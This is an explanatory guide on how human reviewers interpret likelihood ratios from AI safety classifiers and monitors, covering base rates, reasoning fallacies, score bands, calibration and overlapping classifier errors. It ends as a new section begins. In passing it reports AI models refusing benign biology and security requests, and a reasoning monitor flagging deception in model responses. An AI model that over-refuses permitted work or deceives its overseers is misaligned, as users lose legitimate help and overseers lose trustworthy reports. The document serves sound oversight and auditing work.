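# Training human reviewers to interpret likelihood ratios from AI safety classifiers

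## What a likelihood ratio tells a reviewer about a flagged case

An AI safety classifier is a program that scans conversations with an AI system, the accounts behind them, or the system's own behaviour, and flags cases that may be harmful. Many classifiers are language models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models that each screen for one type of policy violation while the conversation continues. A flag is evidence that a case is harmful, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is how many times more probable the flag is if the case is harmful than if the case is harmless.

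Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) report in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* that the great majority of experts in forensic statistics regard the likelihood ratio as the logically correct way to weigh evidence. They also point to many court rulings that misinterpreted it. Reviewers of AI flags face much the same difficulty. They check flagged cases, or audit the classifier that produced them, and have no specialist training in statistics. No published experiment appears to have trained such people to use likelihood ratios, so the evidence on how to teach the skill comes mostly from forensic science, medicine and education.

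### Who reviews flags, and what they decide

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual review process for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The staff may dismiss the case, give it low priority, ban the account, or escalate the case for closer review. A small number of cases are investigated in depth, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic has a similar range of account sanctions, from a warning to termination.

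Some reviewers examine the conduct of AI agents rather than users, and must decide whether to report a model failure. Serious cases can be very rare in this work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months and tens of millions of internal coding runs.

In each of these jobs, the reviewer starts with a flag and needs to know how probable it is that the flagged case is harmful.

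### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, meaning the share of all conversations that are harmful, is 1 in 1,000. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations, so its true-positive rate (called sensitivity in medicine) is 90%. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless conversations, so its false-positive rate is 1%.

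| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The reviewer's queue therefore holds 1,089 conversations, of which 90, or about 8%, are harmful. The share of flagged cases that are harmful is called the positive predictive value, and it is usually what people want to know when they ask how far to trust a flag. The method used here, counting cases from one imagined group instead of working with percentages, is called natural frequencies.

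The likelihood ratio of the flag is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate:

likelihood ratio = 90% ÷ 1% = 90

So a flag is 90 times more probable for a harmful conversation than for a harmless one, and yet roughly eleven out of every twelve flagged conversations are harmless. Both statements are true. Odds are the easiest way to see how they fit together. Odds compare the harmful cases directly with the harmless ones, where a probability compares them with the total. Before anyone knows about the flag, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. These are the prior odds. The odds after taking the flag into account are the posterior odds, and Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, connects the two by a single multiplication:

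posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for "harmful" and F for "flagged":

P(H | F) / P(not H | F) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(F | H) / P(F | not H)

In the example, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. The probability that the case is harmful is the harmful side of the odds divided by the sum of both sides. That is 90 ÷ (90 + 999), which is again about 8%.

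Odds and natural frequencies agree because they are two ways of writing the same calculation. The number of flagged harmful cases is the number of harmful cases times the true-positive rate, and the number of flagged harmless cases is the number of harmless cases times the false-positive rate. Dividing the first number by the second gives the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) gives a medical version. Ten people in 1,000 carry a virus, so the prior odds are 10 to 990, and a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 8 makes them 80 to 990. A second positive test would multiply the odds by 8 again, provided its errors are independent of the first test's. The students in the trial often got the first number right and the second wrong, writing for instance 80 to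 920, as if the two numbers still had to add up to 1,000. They no longer have to, because the likelihood ratio multiplies only the first number, which in a flagged case is the harmful side.

The absence of a flag is also evidence. The classifier leaves 10% of harmful conversations and 99% of harmless ones unflagged, so the likelihood ratio of "no flag" is 10% ÷ 99%, or about 0.1. A ratio below 1 is evidence against harm, and this one lowers the odds of harm from 1:999 to 10:98,901. That means 10 of the 98,911 unflagged conversations are harmful, or about 1 in 9,900. This low rate is reassuring for reviewers who handle the queue, but it makes the classifier harder to audit. Those ten conversations never enter the queue, and an auditor who sampled unflagged conversations at random would read nearly ten thousand, on average, to find one.

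### The same flag in a different stream

Suppose the same classifier screens a second stream, perhaps one made up of conversations from accounts that other people have already reported, in which 1 conversation in 20 is harmful. The prior odds are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies them by 90, as before, which gives posterior odds of 90 to 19, so about 83% of the flagged conversations in this stream are harmful.

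| In 100,000 conversations | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 5,000 |
| Flagged and harmful | 90 | 4,500 |
| Flagged and harmless | 999 | 950 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 90 | 90 |
| Posterior odds | 90 to 999 | 90 to 19 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 83% |

The number of harmful conversations to find has changed, while the classifier is the same and the number of false alarms is almost the same.

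A likelihood ratio carries over between settings better than a positive predictive value because it is calculated from the true-positive and false-positive rates. The first rate covers only harmful cases and the second only harmless ones, so changing the mix of cases changes neither rate. The positive predictive value counts both kinds of case together, so it changes with the mix. Schulz and colleagues therefore credit likelihood ratios with "independence from context", and they note that no single predictive value is generally valid, because the base rate has to be adjusted to the case in hand. If a developer measured a positive predictive value of 83% on a test set with 1 harmful case in 20, that figure would badly mislead reviewers of live traffic with 1 in 1,000, but the likelihood ratio of 90 would still apply.

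The same likelihood ratio would apply to the new stream if its conversations resembled those in the old one. If the new stream contained a lot of crime fiction, and the classifier flagged 5% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, the ratio would fall from 90 to 18. Moving the threshold at which a score becomes a flag also changes the ratio, and a classifier that reports scores can have a separate ratio for each band of scores. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown describes the threshold as the point where a system decides whether a person is role-playing, discussing a fantasy or possibly serious, and expects that tighter reporting by OpenAI will mean more wrongly flagged users. A likelihood ratio carries over to a new stream better than a positive predictive value does, but it is not constant everywhere.

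The reviewer still needs a base rate, and published enforcement figures are not much help. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded and about 0.4% of all bans were overturned, but neither percentage is a false-positive rate, which would need every harmless account that the company screened in its denominator. The percentages also do not show what share of the bans were correct, because the overturned bans exclude wrongly banned users who never appealed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, makes a related complaint that OpenAI disclosed the number of referrals without the number of users or conversations they came from.

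### Three ways to misread the number

Base-rate neglect means judging a flagged case without enough regard for how rare harmful cases are. For example, a reviewer makes this error by concluding that a flagged conversation is about 90% likely to be harmful because the classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations. *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) cites earlier psychology research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people judged whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer and gave too little weight to how many of each the group contained. A trainer can check for this error by asking the reviewer about the same flag in both of the streams above. A reviewer who gives the same answer for both is ignoring the base rate.

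The prosecutor's fallacy is the more specific error of reading the likelihood ratio as if it were the posterior odds. A reviewer who makes this error turns "a flag is 90 times more probable if the conversation is harmful" into "the conversation is 90 times more likely to be harmful than harmless", which would mean a 99% probability of harm. The right answer in the example is 8%, but the slip is easy to miss because the two sentences are worded so similarly. The likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds only when the prior odds are even, that is, when half of all conversations are harmful.

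*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) credits Thompson and Schumann with the term "prosecutor's fallacy". They had met an experienced deputy district attorney who reasoned that if a defendant shares the perpetrator's blood type, and 10% of the population has that type, then the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. They applied the same logic to briefcases. Suppose every lawyer owns a briefcase and so does one person in ten overall. The attorney's method would make any man with a briefcase 90% likely to be a lawyer, which is absurd, because people who are not lawyers vastly outnumber those who are. Thompson and Schumann then calculated the correct probability in the blood-type case for a suspect whom the other evidence makes 20% likely to be guilty. The prior odds are 1 to 4 and the match has a likelihood ratio of 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 4, or a 71% probability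 of guilt.

They also described the reverse mistake, the defense attorney's fallacy, which is to dismiss a match as irrelevant because thousands of other people would match too. A reviewer who has just learned the 8% figure might similarly dismiss a flag because 999 harmless conversations were also flagged. But the flag raised the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, and flagging reduced the number of conversations to review from 100,000 to 1,089. The 8% is also only a starting point. Reading the conversation provides more evidence, and the posterior odds from the flag become the prior odds for weighing that evidence.

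Researchers can measure how much a person has overweighted or underweighted a piece of evidence. They ask for the person's odds before and after seeing it and divide the second figure by the first. Morrison and colleagues call the result the effective likelihood ratio, which shows how much weight the person gave the evidence. A reviewer who starts at odds of 1 to 999 and moves to 90 to 1 has treated a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 as though its ratio were about 90,000. A reviewer who ignores the flag has an effective likelihood ratio of 1.

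An effective likelihood ratio can fall below 1 even when the evidence points towards harm. This is the weak-evidence effect, in which people treat weak evidence for a hypothesis as evidence against it. Brown University (2011), announcing experiments by the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, reported that people who receive weak evidence for a prediction can rate it as less likely than people who receive no evidence. Suppose a second, much cruder signal in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 2. It should raise the odds of harm slightly, from 1:999 to 2:999. A reviewer who thinks "if that is all the system could find, this person is probably fine" has lowered the odds instead.

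Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, argue that it can be reasonable to treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it when it comes from an advocate, who would have shown something stronger if it existed. They tested this with a game in which five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, were hidden from a judge. A contestant known to want the verdict "longer than five inches on average" (or, for other participants, "shorter") revealed one stick. Some participants saw a stick only one inch to the contestant's side of the midpoint. Of the 723 people who completed the task, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. In this group, the weak stick moved judgements away from the contestant's claim, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 238 had no such expectation, and their average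 was 50.1, almost exactly neutral.

A classifier with a fixed threshold does not choose which evidence to present, so for an ordinary flag it is a mistake to infer from a weak signal that the other evidence is weaker. That inference could be reasonable if the review screen displays only the highest of many signals, because all the others would then be weaker. Reviewers therefore need to know how the system selects what they see. Verbal labels may also matter. One common scale, which Morrison and colleagues reproduce, labels any ratio from 10 up to 100 "moderate support", and a reviewer might take "moderate" to mean weak.

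### Why the probability does not settle the decision

The flag in the example has a strength of 90, and in the first stream it gives an 8% probability of harm. To decide what to do, a reviewer also needs to consider how bad each kind of error would be.

Let M be the loss from a miss (leaving a harmful case alone) and A the loss from a false alarm (acting on a harmless one). If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is p × M from leaving the case alone and (1 − p) × A from acting. Acting has the lower expected loss when the odds of harm, p ÷ (1 − p), are greater than A ÷ M. This simplified rule assumes that action prevents the harm and that correct action causes no loss. At odds of about 1 to 11, acting on the flag alone makes sense if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing almost any serious harm is easily more than 11 times as bad as wasting ten minutes of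 a colleague's time. Sending police to someone's home is harder to justify, because on the flag alone they would visit about eleven harmless users for every harmful one.

Referring a flagged user to the police can cause harm, and so can deciding not to. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection identified the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account, considered a referral to the Canadian police and decided against it. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026) recounts. OpenAI explained its caution by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in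 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised, according to DW.

On 2 December 2026, South Korean police made such a visit to a man who had threatened, in a chat with Claude, to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic had passed his messages to the FBI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that the officers found no explosives and concluded that there was no danger, and that the man told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke.

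Both cases also show that "harmful" needs a definition before anyone calculates anything. The man in South Korea did write a threat, but he had no bomb. Van Rootselaar's account broke OpenAI's usage policy, and the company acted on that violation. But a likelihood ratio measured for policy violations does not show whether a user poses an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, which has a far lower base rate.

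Even people who agree on the facts and the odds can disagree about how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, summarising an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting at OpenAI in the summer of 2025 where staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referral. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then typical, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI has since changed its procedures and now says it would refer Van Rootselaar's account if it came up today.

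## What safety classifiers report, and when a likelihood ratio can be trusted

The running example assumed a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which give a likelihood ratio of 90. A reviewer at an AI company may have neither rate. The review screen might show only a flag, a score or a written verdict, and developers' published figures for their classifiers often omit one of the two rates.

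### What a classifier's output looks like

Most classifiers first produce a score. *PSA*, a forum post about reporting results from classifiers that detect misaligned AI, explains that people can loosely read the score as the classifier's confidence. Comparing the score with a threshold turns it into "yes", "no" or, less often, "I don't know". A reviewer who sees only a "yes" cannot tell whether the score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it.

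*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, which are small models that compute a score from the internal activity of the language model they monitor. Google DeepMind built these probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team also tested a separate language model that reads each request under written instructions and returns a verdict without a score or threshold. In a combined version, the probe decides the cases where its score is very high or very low, and the language model decides the rest.

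Some classifiers report the kind of harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a text concerns biology, followed by a reasoning model that assigns the text to a category of biological threat, if any applies. OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash matching (comparing files with known harmful ones), which give only a yes or no.

The strength of a written verdict as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, even if the verdict looks more considered than a score. The verdict can also change when the model reads the same text again. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort the same 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics five times. About 5% of the questions changed topic at least once.

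### What developers publish

Flag volume, the share of queries a classifier flags, is among the easiest figures to find. It cannot give a likelihood ratio by itself because it mixes correct flags with false alarms, but it does limit how high the false-positive rate can be. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the newest system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. If harmful queries make up a negligible share of traffic, the newest system's false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

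According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a monitor reading the models' written reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking. These percentages count flagged responses, so estimating the rate of actual deception also requires knowing how often the monitor errs.

Other documents give precision and recall, which are machine-learning names for the positive predictive value and the true-positive rate. For the biology classifier in ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reports a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. To calculate a likelihood ratio from these two numbers, the reader also needs to know how much of the test material concerned biology. If half of it did, the prior odds were even and the likelihood ratio was 2.8. If 1% of it did, the ratio was about 277. Either ratio would measure evidence that a text is about biology,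 not evidence that it is dangerous.

Developers also set their thresholds by different rules. OpenAI chose one that catches at least 95% of biology content, whatever the resulting false-positive rate. Anthropic's researchers set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, regardless of how many harmful cases this missed. Google DeepMind's researchers minimised a weighted sum of error rates in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the miss rate. Flags from two equally good classifiers could therefore have very different likelihood ratios.

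The base rate is the hardest figure to estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. For psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. From the percentages of users, Platformer calculated that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal intent and 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania.

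The right base rate therefore depends on whether the reviewer is judging a user or a single message. The prior odds that a single message shows signs of psychosis or mania are 1 to 9,999, so a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to be as likely right as wrong. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

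No public document from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to describe giving reviewers a likelihood ratio, though the companies' internal tools may show one.

### How to derive a likelihood ratio from test data

An auditor with labelled test data can work one out. The auditor runs the classifier on harmful and harmless cases, using the same threshold as in live use, and counts the flags in each group:

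likelihood ratio = (flagged harmful ÷ all harmful) ÷ (flagged harmless ÷ all harmless)

The test set used to estimate a likelihood ratio does not need a realistic mix of harmful and harmless cases. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on 918 short attack requests and 33,132 ordinary prompts. The probe they selected for further study caught 91.42% of the attacks and flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 131.

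*BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs that AI agents produce, reports likelihood ratios for refusals by AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of benign ones, a ratio of 11.5. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of benign ones, a ratio of 2.2. Sonnet refused more of the toxins, but its refusals are much weaker evidence of a toxin because it also refused many more benign sequences. The paper cautions that a refusal is a policy response and does not establish that the model recognised a hazard.

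*PSA* asks researchers to publish the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Dividing the true-positive rate by the matching false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio. The area under the ROC curve is reported more often, but it combines results from every threshold, so it doesn't give a likelihood ratio for a particular flag.

A likelihood ratio depends on how the requests used to calculate it were labelled. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", and says that its cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some benign uses to leave a safety margin. A benign request inside that margin would not count as a false positive by Anthropic's definition, but it would for a reviewer who must decide whether a user means harm. Counting such requests as false positives would give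 the reviewer a lower likelihood ratio than the one calculated from Anthropic's definition.

Labels can also be wrong or disputed. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies to distressed users were desirable. If an auditor measures a false-positive rate of 1%, then rechecks the false alarms and finds that half were harmful, the true rate is about 0.5% and the likelihood ratio is roughly double the first estimate.

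### Splitting flags into score bands

Suppose the classifier in the running example also reports scores, and its 1,089 flags fall into two bands. The top band contains 60% of all harmful conversations and 0.05% of all harmless ones. The lower band contains 30% of the harmful conversations and 0.95% of the harmless ones.

| In 100,000 conversations | Harmful | Harmless | Likelihood ratio | Share harmful |
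|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band | 60 | 50 | 1,200 | 55% |
| Lower band | 30 | 949 | about 32 | 3% |
| All flags | 90 | 999 | 90 | 8% |

The ratio of 90 is correct for a reviewer who knows only that the classifier flagged the conversation. Once the reviewer can also see the band, 90 is too low for the top band and too high for the lower one. A reviewer who starts with the top band reads 110 conversations and finds 60 of the 90 harmful conversations that the classifier flagged. In the top band, acting on the flag alone makes sense even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, while in the lower band a miss would have to be about 32 times as bad.

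### Why a raw score is neither a probability nor a likelihood ratio

A score of 0.99 means a 99% probability of harm only if the classifier is calibrated for the stream of conversations it is scoring, so that 99% of the conversations with that score are harmful. A classifier calibrated for one mix of conversations can be badly wrong for another.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers for Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. Because of this even split, the classifiers effectively start from prior odds of 1 to 1. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on that split, a score of 0.99 means posterior odds of 99 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 99. The researchers assumed that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of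 real traffic. If, for example, 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the same likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 99 to 999, or a 9% probability of harm.

For other mixes, the conversion is:

likelihood ratio = (score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ odds of harm in the training data

If 1 training case in 5 had been harmful, the training odds would have been 1 to 4, and the same score would imply a likelihood ratio of 396.

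This formula works only for calibrated scores, and many scores are not calibrated. Yorke extracted a score from GPT-4o's internal probabilities and warns that it is "not a calibrated probability of correctness". Eight versions of the set-up, each with different instructions, were all between 68% and 70% accurate, but a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a human would have sent 0.9% of answers in one version and 41.0% in another. In the version with 0.9%, more than 99% of answers scored at least 0.99, so if the scores had been calibrated, accuracy would have been at least 98%. In some versions, the score could also come from a point before the model had reached its final answer.

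It is safer to use the score only to sort cases into bands, and to measure each band's likelihood ratio on labelled data.

### What a small test set can show

An auditor who runs a classifier on 300 harmless cases and gets no false positives cannot rule out a false-positive rate near 1%. A classifier with a true rate of 1% would get the same result about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. With a true-positive rate of 90%, the likelihood ratio could therefore be as low as 90, which in the main example means a flagged case has an 8% probability of being harmful. Using the measured false-positive rate of zero would instead make the likelihood ratio infinite and every flag proof of harm.

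Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If *n* cases produce no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the top band's false-positive rate is no higher than 0.05%, an auditor would need to test about 6,000 harmless cases and find none in that band.

Narrow bands make the problem worse because fewer test cases fall into each. In a test with 10,000 harmless cases, about five would land in the top band. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 500 to 3,700, even if the true-positive rate is known exactly. In the main example, the probability of harm for a top-band flag could then be anywhere from 34% to 79%.

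Errors in the false-positive rate usually change the likelihood ratio more than errors in the true-positive rate. The ratio falls by a ninth if the true-positive rate is 80% instead of 90%, but it halves if the false-positive rate is 2% instead of 1%. In *BioFirewall*, the confidence intervals for Opus 4.8's refusal rate are 4.2% to 9.4% on benign sequences and 63.7% to 84.6% on toxins. Combining the least favourable ends gives a ratio of about 7, and the most favourable ends give about 20.

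Harmful test cases can be scarce too. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra omits results on some monitor tests when there are fewer than three positive cases. Three is still very few, since a monitor that catches only 37% of such cases would catch all three about one time in twenty.

Auditors who check only the flagged cases face the same uncertainty. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a hand check of 67 language model responses that a filter had flagged as refusals. The filter was right about 63 of them, or 94%, with a confidence interval from 85% to 98%. That interval is wide when expressed as odds, running from about 6 to 1 up to 49 to 1.

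### When the traffic changes

A larger test set does not help if its cases differ from the ones that reviewers see. Kramár and colleagues tested the same probe, with the same threshold, on several kinds of traffic. Their published error rates give these likelihood ratios:

| Attacks | Harmless cases | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | Ordinary prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 131 |
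| Short requests | Security questions | 91.4% | 6.7% | 14 |
| Very long requests | Very long coding requests | 97.0% | 1.2% | 79 |
| Multi-turn conversations | Multi-turn security conversations | 73.8% | 11.5% | 6 |

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 131 gives a 12% probability of harm and a ratio of 6 gives about 0.6%. A reviewer who applied the ratio of 131 for ordinary prompts to long discussions between security professionals, where the ratio is 6, would overestimate the probability of harm about eighteenfold.

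Even the likelihood ratio of 6 is uncertain. Every false-positive rate in the paper for harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so the test set probably contained only 61 of them, of which the probe flagged seven. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 6% to 22%, which would put the likelihood ratio between about 3 and 13.

The likelihood ratio of a flag depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as their topic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. If the classifiers caught 90% of harmful requests in both settings, the likelihood ratio would fall from 60 to about 3.5. The paper attributes the errors mainly to the classifiers' limited ability to handle hard chemistry, and reports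 that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them.

A low overall flag rate can hide such differences. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports Anthropic's figure that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. If a classifier flags almost everything in a stream, harmful or not, the likelihood ratio of its flags is close to 1, and a flag gives the reviewer almost no information about whether an item is harmful.

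A team can watch for some of these changes without labelling many cases. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so the flag rate is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate (1.09% compared with 1% in the main example). A sudden rise in flags means either the false-positive rate or the amount of misuse has gone up, and reading a sample of the new flags should show which. A fall in the true-positive rate is much harder to notice, because the missed cases never reach the queue.

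### When two classifiers flag the same case

A second flag raises the odds of harm by less than its likelihood ratio if the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a second classifier flags 80% of harmful conversations and 4% of harmless ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 20. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, a second flag raises the odds from 90:999 to 1,800:999, which raises the probability of harm from 8% to 64%.

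But both classifiers might wrongly flag the same crime fiction. Suppose that, among the conversations the first has already flagged, the second still flags 80% of the harmful ones but now flags 40% of the harmless ones instead of 4%. Its likelihood ratio for these conversations is only 2.

| Among the 1,089 conversations with a first flag | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a second flag | 72 | 72 |
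| Harmless, with a second flag | 40 | 400 |
| Likelihood ratio of the second flag | 20 | 2 |
| Share harmful after both flags | 64% | 15% |

To combine two flags correctly, a reviewer multiplies the odds after the first flag by the second classifier's likelihood ratio among cases the first classifier flagged. The second classifier's overall ratio works only if the two classifiers' errors are independent.

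Yorke's experiment shows how strongly errors can overlap when the verdicts come from one model. All eight versions gave the same answer, and disagreed with the human coders, on 191 of 1,199 questions. Eight independent classifiers that were each wrong 30% of the time would, on average, all be wrong on fewer than one of the 1,199. The main version was right on 69.6% of all the questions and on 79.0% of those where the other seven agreed with it. The odds that it was right rose from 2.3 to 3.8, so the agreement of the other seven had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

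Classifiers that work in different ways may overlap less. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a probe with two separately trained language-model classifiers, and found that the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two language models' scores did with each other. They measured this on attempts to get harmful answers, so the result is weak evidence of whether the classifiers raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations, which was the problem in the example. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests, and keeps this separate from training its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but separate training does not guarantee independent errors.

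Some systems combine the evidence before a reviewer sees it. In Anthropic's newest system, a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score is a weighted combination of both scores. A reviewer should use one likelihood ratio for that final score, because multiplying separate ratios for the two stages would assume that the stages are independent, which nobody has shown.

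When the classifiers report separately, an auditor can measure the second classifier's likelihood ratio on the cases the first has flagged. The review queue is a good place to do this because reviewers have to judge those cases anyway. In the running example, the queue would supply 90 harmful and 999 harmless conversations, provided the reviewers judged them correctly and without seeing the second classifier's output.

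## Experiments on people who read likelihood ratios without training

After an auditor measures a likelihood ratio, reviewers have to read it alongside a flagged case. Since the 1990s, researchers have shown likelihood ratios to students and mock jurors, nearly always without explaining what the number means. Most participants gave large ratios far too little weight, and most of the students who had to calculate with a ratio got the answer wrong.

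### Asking for beliefs and asking for a calculation

Most of these experiments ask people what they believe before and after they see the evidence. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) used a summary of a larceny trial. According to slides from NSW Public Defenders, participants read the facts of the case, chose whether the defendant was more likely to be guilty or not guilty, and stated how many times more likely. Then they read the expert's evidence and answered both questions again.

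The effective likelihood ratio is the participant's second answer divided by the first, with both written as odds of guilt. A participant who moves from thinking innocence four times as likely as guilt (odds of 0.25) to thinking guilt twice as likely as innocence (odds of 2) has an effective ratio of 2 ÷ 0.25, or 8. If the expert stated a ratio of 450, this participant gave the evidence much less weight than the expert intended. The measure works for any starting belief, which is useful because a trial summary has no correct prior odds.

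Morrison and colleagues' review describes some problems with this measure. Many experimenters asked for a probability from 0 to 100 instead of odds. If people answer in whole numbers and avoid 0 and 100, the largest possible move is from 1% to 99%, an effective ratio of 9,801, so nobody could give a stated ratio of 1 million its full weight. The measure also can't distinguish correct reasoning from the prosecutor's fallacy when a participant starts at even odds, because with a stated ratio of 30, both lead to final odds of 30 to 1. Morrison and colleagues therefore advise asking the same people for odds before and after the evidence, about a case that few would start at even odds.

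In the other kind of experiment, researchers give participants the base rate and the accuracy of a test, ask for the resulting probability, and mark the answer right or wrong. A wrong answer usually means the participant could not do the calculation. A low effective likelihood ratio is harder to interpret, because the participant may have misunderstood the number or understood it but distrusted the expert.

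### Larger ratios count for more, up to a point

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which researchers showed people numerical likelihood ratios. They first looked for sensitivity, which means giving more weight to a larger ratio than to a smaller one. Eleven papers tested for it, and with few exceptions the participants were sensitive, whether they read numbers or words. Morrison and colleagues call this a low bar, since anyone who knows that a million is a large number can meet it.

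Even this modest success may be partly due to the ratios researchers chose. Most of the experiments compared only two, such as 100 and 1 million. In those that compared more, raising the ratio sometimes had little or no effect. Martire and colleagues' participants gave more weight to a ratio of 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, average belief was about the same for ratios of 5 and 55, and higher but again about the same for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into "small" and "large", with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450.

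They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and they ask for new experiments with at least two values on each side of the boundary. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, the response scale could also explain the flat stretch at the top. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and someone who starts at even odds should answer 99.8 for a ratio of 550 and almost exactly 100 for 550,000. Martire and colleagues asked for odds, which have no upper limit, so their result is better evidence of a step.

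If the step is real, it would be a problem for people who review AI flags. The likelihood ratios calculated earlier from Google DeepMind's test results ran from 6 to 131, and most would count as "small". In a stream where 1 conversation in 20 is harmful, a ratio of 6 gives a 24% probability of harm and a ratio of 79 gives 81%. A reviewer who responds to both ratios in the same way would miss that difference.

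### A ratio of a million can have an effect below ten

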